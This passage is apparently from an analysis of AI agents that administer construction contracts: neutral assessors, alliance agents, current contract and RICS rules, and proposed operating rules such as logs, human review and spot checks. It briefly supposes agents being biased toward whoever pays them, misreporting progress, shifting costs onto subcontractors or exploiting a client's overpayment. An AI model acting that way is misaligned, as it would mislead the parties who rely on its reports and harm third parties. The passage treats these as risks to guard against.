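A public client must also be careful about rewarding contractors for good behaviour. In the Canadian part of *Artificial intelligence and construction contracts* (Jones, 2026), the lawyer Christophe Shammas explains that if a client's AI scored bids using weightings missing from the tender documents, a losing bidder could argue that the client had breached its duty of fairness. A client that wants to give credit for honest claims should therefore say so in the tender.

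### Applying the contract for both parties

The neutral agent tries to make

|*X* − *E*|

as small as possible, so it treats overpaying by £5,000 as just as bad as underpaying by £5,000. Both parties should instruct it and share its cost. They should both be able to see any fact it relies on, but neither should give it legal advice or the lowest offer it would accept. In the cable example, the agent tells both sides about the cable when it sees the photograph.

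This formula can give surprising results when a claim is either wholly valid or worthless. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the entitlement is £60,000 and a 60% chance that it is zero. For any *X* between those figures, its expected error is

0.6*X* + 0.4(60,000 − *X*) = 24,000 + 0.2*X*,

which is smallest when *X* is zero. The agent therefore rejects every claim that is more likely to fail than to succeed, as a court would. If the contractor had ten such claims, it would probably get nothing for any of them, even though about four were valid. Two negotiators might have settled each for around £24,000. The agent should therefore report the 40% chance as well as its proposed figure, in case the parties would rather settle.

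A party could skew the results by withholding unfavourable records, so the agent needs access to both sides' files. The client could also influence the agent if only the client paid for it. NEC traces the project manager's double role, as the client's agent and a fair certifier, to an 1854 case involving the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. People still doubt that one person can do both. BCLP's *FIDIC Contracts* (2026) reports that contractors at a FIDIC conference in December 2025 questioned whether an Engineer could be neutral while the client paid the Engineer's wages.

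Under FIDIC's 2017 contracts, the client can't require the Engineer to get the client's consent before making a determination. An AI assessor needs a similar safeguard, so that the client can't edit an assessment before the contractor sees it. The parties could also test the agent by giving it the same facts twice and changing only which side pays for it. If the proposed figure changes, the agent is probably biased.

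This agent cannot argue for either party, but each can keep its own adviser, a person or another AI agent, to do that. Both parties also have to trust the agent, and that trust will take longer to build. They could start by giving it questions whose answers are easy to check, such as how much earth a crew has moved, and let people decide disputes about what the contract means.

The construction industry is divided over going further. White & Case's *Smart dispute boards* describes 2024 guidelines for dispute boards, the panels of experts that settle disagreements on large projects. The guidelines forbid boards from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI and require everyone involved to disclose how they intend to use it.

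BCLP reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitrator using 1,500 construction awards. It handles low-value disputes between two parties under a human arbitrator's oversight and reportedly cuts costs by 30% and time by 25%. Delegates at FIDIC's conference considered whether its contracts should use AI to decide disputes. The most common answer was "not at any level, yet", closely followed by yes at every stage.

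The neutral mandate works best for contracts that already have an administrator, such as those from NEC and FIDIC, and for large numbers of small, factual claims. An agent that proposes figures for the project manager to review could save both sides time. A contractor shouldn't rely on the neutral agent alone if the client has another agent arguing for the lowest price.

### Keeping down the total cost of an alliance

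An alliance agent takes instructions from the board, and the members pay for it as a project cost. Members should let it see everything about the project but can keep their other business private. According to Fenwick Elliott, alliancing aims for a team of people who seek the best result for the project rather than for their own employers. The agent would seek the same result. It warns about the cable because doing so saves £140,000.

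Total cost has to account for the building's quality and running costs too. Otherwise the agent could recommend pumps that save £50,000 now but cost another £200,000 to run. The agent could also save the alliance money by pushing costs onto subcontractors outside it, so the board should count those subcontractors' losses.

A member could also use the agent to make the project look cheaper than it is. Under NEC's alliance contract, as Pinsent Masons explains, the alliance manager periodically compares the cost so far with the budget for the completed work. Suppose the members have spent £5.2 million of a £10 million budget. If the work is 50% complete, they are £200,000 over budget, but if the agent reports 54%, they appear to be £200,000 under. Someone other than the agent should measure progress before the members share any gain.

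This mandate fails if the members do not really share the gains and losses. Suppose a contractor bears 30% of any overspend, up to a maximum of £600,000. Once the project is £2 million over budget, further overspending costs the contractor nothing. If the contractor still earns a 10% fee on its costs, silence about the cable is again worth £14,000 to it. An article on Hong Kong practice that NEC published calls for moving "beyond rigid pain-share caps" towards more balanced risk sharing.

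The board could remove the cap, or stop paying a fee on costs above it. The agent could also tell the board when a member is close to its limit, so people know whose reports to check more carefully. These changes won't help much if one powerful member set an unrealistic budget and the others expect to lose money whatever they do.

Members can also still claim against each other for deliberate breach. The lawyer Sheena Sood points out that NEC's alliance contract makes this exception wider and less clear than usual. An agent could make such claims easier to prove. If it reminded a member to report a risk and a manager dismissed the reminder, the log could be evidence that the later silence was deliberate.

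The alliance mandate suits alliance contracts and, to a lesser extent, target-cost contracts, where the client and contractor share savings against a target cost. Beale & Co notes that JCT published its first mainstream target-cost contract in 2025. Under an ordinary fixed-price contract, the contractor has little reason to pay for an agent whose savings go to the client.

### What contracts and professional bodies say about AI

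Standard building contracts barely help companies choose among these mandates. Jones, a British construction lawyer, writes that the JCT and NEC forms do not address AI and assume that human professionals make the decisions. Danish standard forms do not address AI either. Bracewell (2026) finds nothing about liability for AI in the forms of the American Institute of Architects (AIA). Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* says that the standard of care for professionals has been slow to change in the main American forms.

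Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 public technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that even these rarely addressed AI. Publishers have moved faster to add AI to their own products. AIA Contract Documents (2026) launched an assistant in August that guides users through its forms. Its survey of event attendees, reported in *How AI Is Changing Construction Contract Management*, found that they wanted AI to help them understand contracts rather than automate decisions.

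The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), which publishes contracts for building process plants, added guidance on AI to eight of its forms in October 2025. IChemE's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that people should be able to verify AI output by independent means. Its principles include fairness in contractual arrangements and a way to challenge results. It tells the parties to provide for the risks but does not say who should bear them.

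*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Jenner Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets binding rules for surveyors, who prepare and assess many construction claims. The rules have applied to members of RICS, the surveyors' professional body, since March 2026. If AI output materially affects a surveyor's work, a named surveyor must decide in writing whether it is reliable and take responsibility for that decision. Firms that produce a high volume of AI output can check random samples instead of every item.

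RICS members must also tell their clients in advance, in writing, when and why they will use AI. A surveyor who prepares claims for a contractor must tell the contractor, but the rule does not require them to tell the company receiving the claim.

Some clients demand that information themselves. California Courts' *GenAI Contract Provisions* require a contractor to report uses of generative AI that have a material impact, and let the court stop any unreported use. Beale & Co says some public procurement, particularly in Britain, now requires bidders to disclose their use of AI. In another article, Beale & Co advises companies to disclose it internally and externally and to keep people in charge of critical decisions.

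Private clients have started to add their own terms. Croft and Hughes, in *AI* (August 2026), reported seeing clients limit which systems contractors could use, forbid them to enter the client's data into those systems, and make them fully responsible for the results. They generally did not see clauses banning AI. Croft and Hughes advise contractors to accept responsibility only for systems they control, and only for using those with reasonable skill and care.

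A ban on entering client data could stop a contract agent from working, since the project manager's emails and drawings are among the main things it has to read. RICS also requires its firms to get written consent from the people affected before uploading confidential data. The client could use these restrictions to influence the agent's mandate, for example by agreeing to let the contractor's agent read its emails if the contractor adopts the bounded mandate and shows the client the list of duties.

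These clauses mostly cover errors, data and who pays when something goes wrong, and none specifies whose interests an agent should serve. A clause on the mandate could state the agent's duties to the counterparty and what the agent has authority to do, such as sending notices but not accepting quotations above £10,000. Riedl and Desai explain that under agency law, a counterparty can normally assume that an agent has the authority it claims. Stating the limit in the contract would spare both companies an argument about what the agent appeared to have authority to accept.

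### Rules for running a contract agent

The table lists seven rules that would work with most of these mandates. Rules, or parts of rules, marked "Inference" follow from the law and examples, but none of these professional bodies and law firms has recommended them for AI agents.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn before claiming | Costs that grow while the agent prepares a claim | More warnings for the project manager to record | NEC4 requires warnings; making them the agent's first step is an inference |
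| Report events in both directions | A search that finds only money owed to the principal | The principal learns of debts it might have missed | Inference |
| Separate fact from argument | Opinions that look like evidence | Weak evidence becomes easier to see | Inference, though IChemE wants output that people can verify |
| Raise a noticed mistake with the principal | Software exploiting an oversight that no person knows about | The principal can no longer plead ignorance | Inference |
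| Set a threshold for trivial claims | Paperwork that costs more than the claim is worth | Some valid money | Inference |
| Let a person decide whether to drop a claim | Software giving away the principal's money | A manager's time | Law firms and RICS call for human judgment; applying it here is an inference |
| Keep logs | Disputes about what the agent saw and did | Storage, and evidence the other side may use | Bracewell and Mayer Brown |

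Warnings can cause trouble if they sound like accusations. Thawrani, who runs NEC's contracts business, says in *The contract is the project* that people sometimes use early warnings as "blame mechanisms". To avoid sounding accusatory, the agent should describe the problem, its likely effect and what the parties could do about it, without saying whose fault it is. For the cable, it could give the location, say that the crew will arrive in three weeks, and ask whether the project manager wants to move the trench.

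An agent that reports in both directions tells its principal about failed tests and missed dates as well as possible claims. It should not automatically send all of this to the client, since the contract may not require it. If an agent reports 40 events in the contractor's favour over six months and none against the contractor, the contractor should check what the agent has been searching for.

A notice that separates fact from argument might first state that a crane stood idle from 3 to 7 March, with a link to the site diary. The argument that the client's late drawings caused the delay would go in a separate part. The project manager could then accept the dates and dispute the cause. The separation also helps the contractor's own manager check the notice, because people are less likely to check complex output, according to research reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction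 Projects*.

When the agent notices a mistake, it should tell a manager and do nothing to take advantage of the mistake until the manager replies. For example, a client might pay £41,000 when the certificate says £14,000. The agent should not contact the client, since it may have misread the certificate or missed a second payment. The manager should correct the error. If the manager tells the agent to keep quiet, the company has at least made that choice knowingly and cannot blame the software.

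A threshold should reflect both sides' costs. If the contractor spends £100 preparing a claim and the client spends £300 answering it, a £350 claim costs the two companies more than it transfers. But thirty such claims add up to £10,500, and a contractor that ignores them may lose the right to the money after eight weeks. The companies could amend the contract so that neither side claims for single events below £400 and the client pays a fixed allowance for them instead. The same limit should apply to the client's deductions.

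*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in bargaining, distinguishes three ways to divide the work. The AI can propose and the person decide, the person can propose and the AI criticise, or the AI can decide while the person watches. The first arrangement seems best for dropping a claim, because a manager may know things about the client that the agent does not. If the deadline is close and nobody has answered, the agent should send a notice of a well-supported claim, because the contractor can withdraw a claim later but may not be able to revive an expired one.

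Managers may approve whatever the agent recommends. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* cites evidence that people rely less blindly on software when they have to take an extra step. A contractor could therefore ask managers to write down how much the relationship matters before they see the agent's advice.

The contractor also has to decide how much output people will read. Suppose an agent drafts 80 notices a week, four of which contain a serious error, and a manager checks ten at random. The chance that the manager sees none of the four bad ones is

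(70 × 69 × 68 × 67) ÷ (80 × 79 × 78 × 77),

or about 58%. Random checks are useful for measuring how often the agent makes common mistakes, but they are a poor way to catch a rare one. A person should therefore read every notice that claims a large sum, accuses the client of a breach or gives up a right.

The parties also need to plan for the agent's logs. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that companies secure access to an agent's instructions, model version and record of decisions, and keep that access for a reasonable period after the supplier's contract ends. Bracewell warns that the most useful records may be on a supplier's computers and may be lost unless someone asks the supplier to keep them. Mayer Brown also recommends deciding in advance who can suspend the agent.

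The contractor will need those records even if the supplier caused the error. Shammas thinks that if an AI tool misreads the notice period and the contractor misses the deadline, a Canadian court is unlikely to excuse it. The contractor would lose its claim against the client and could then try to recover the money from the supplier. Bracewell warns that a supplier's standard terms may limit its liability to the subscription fee.
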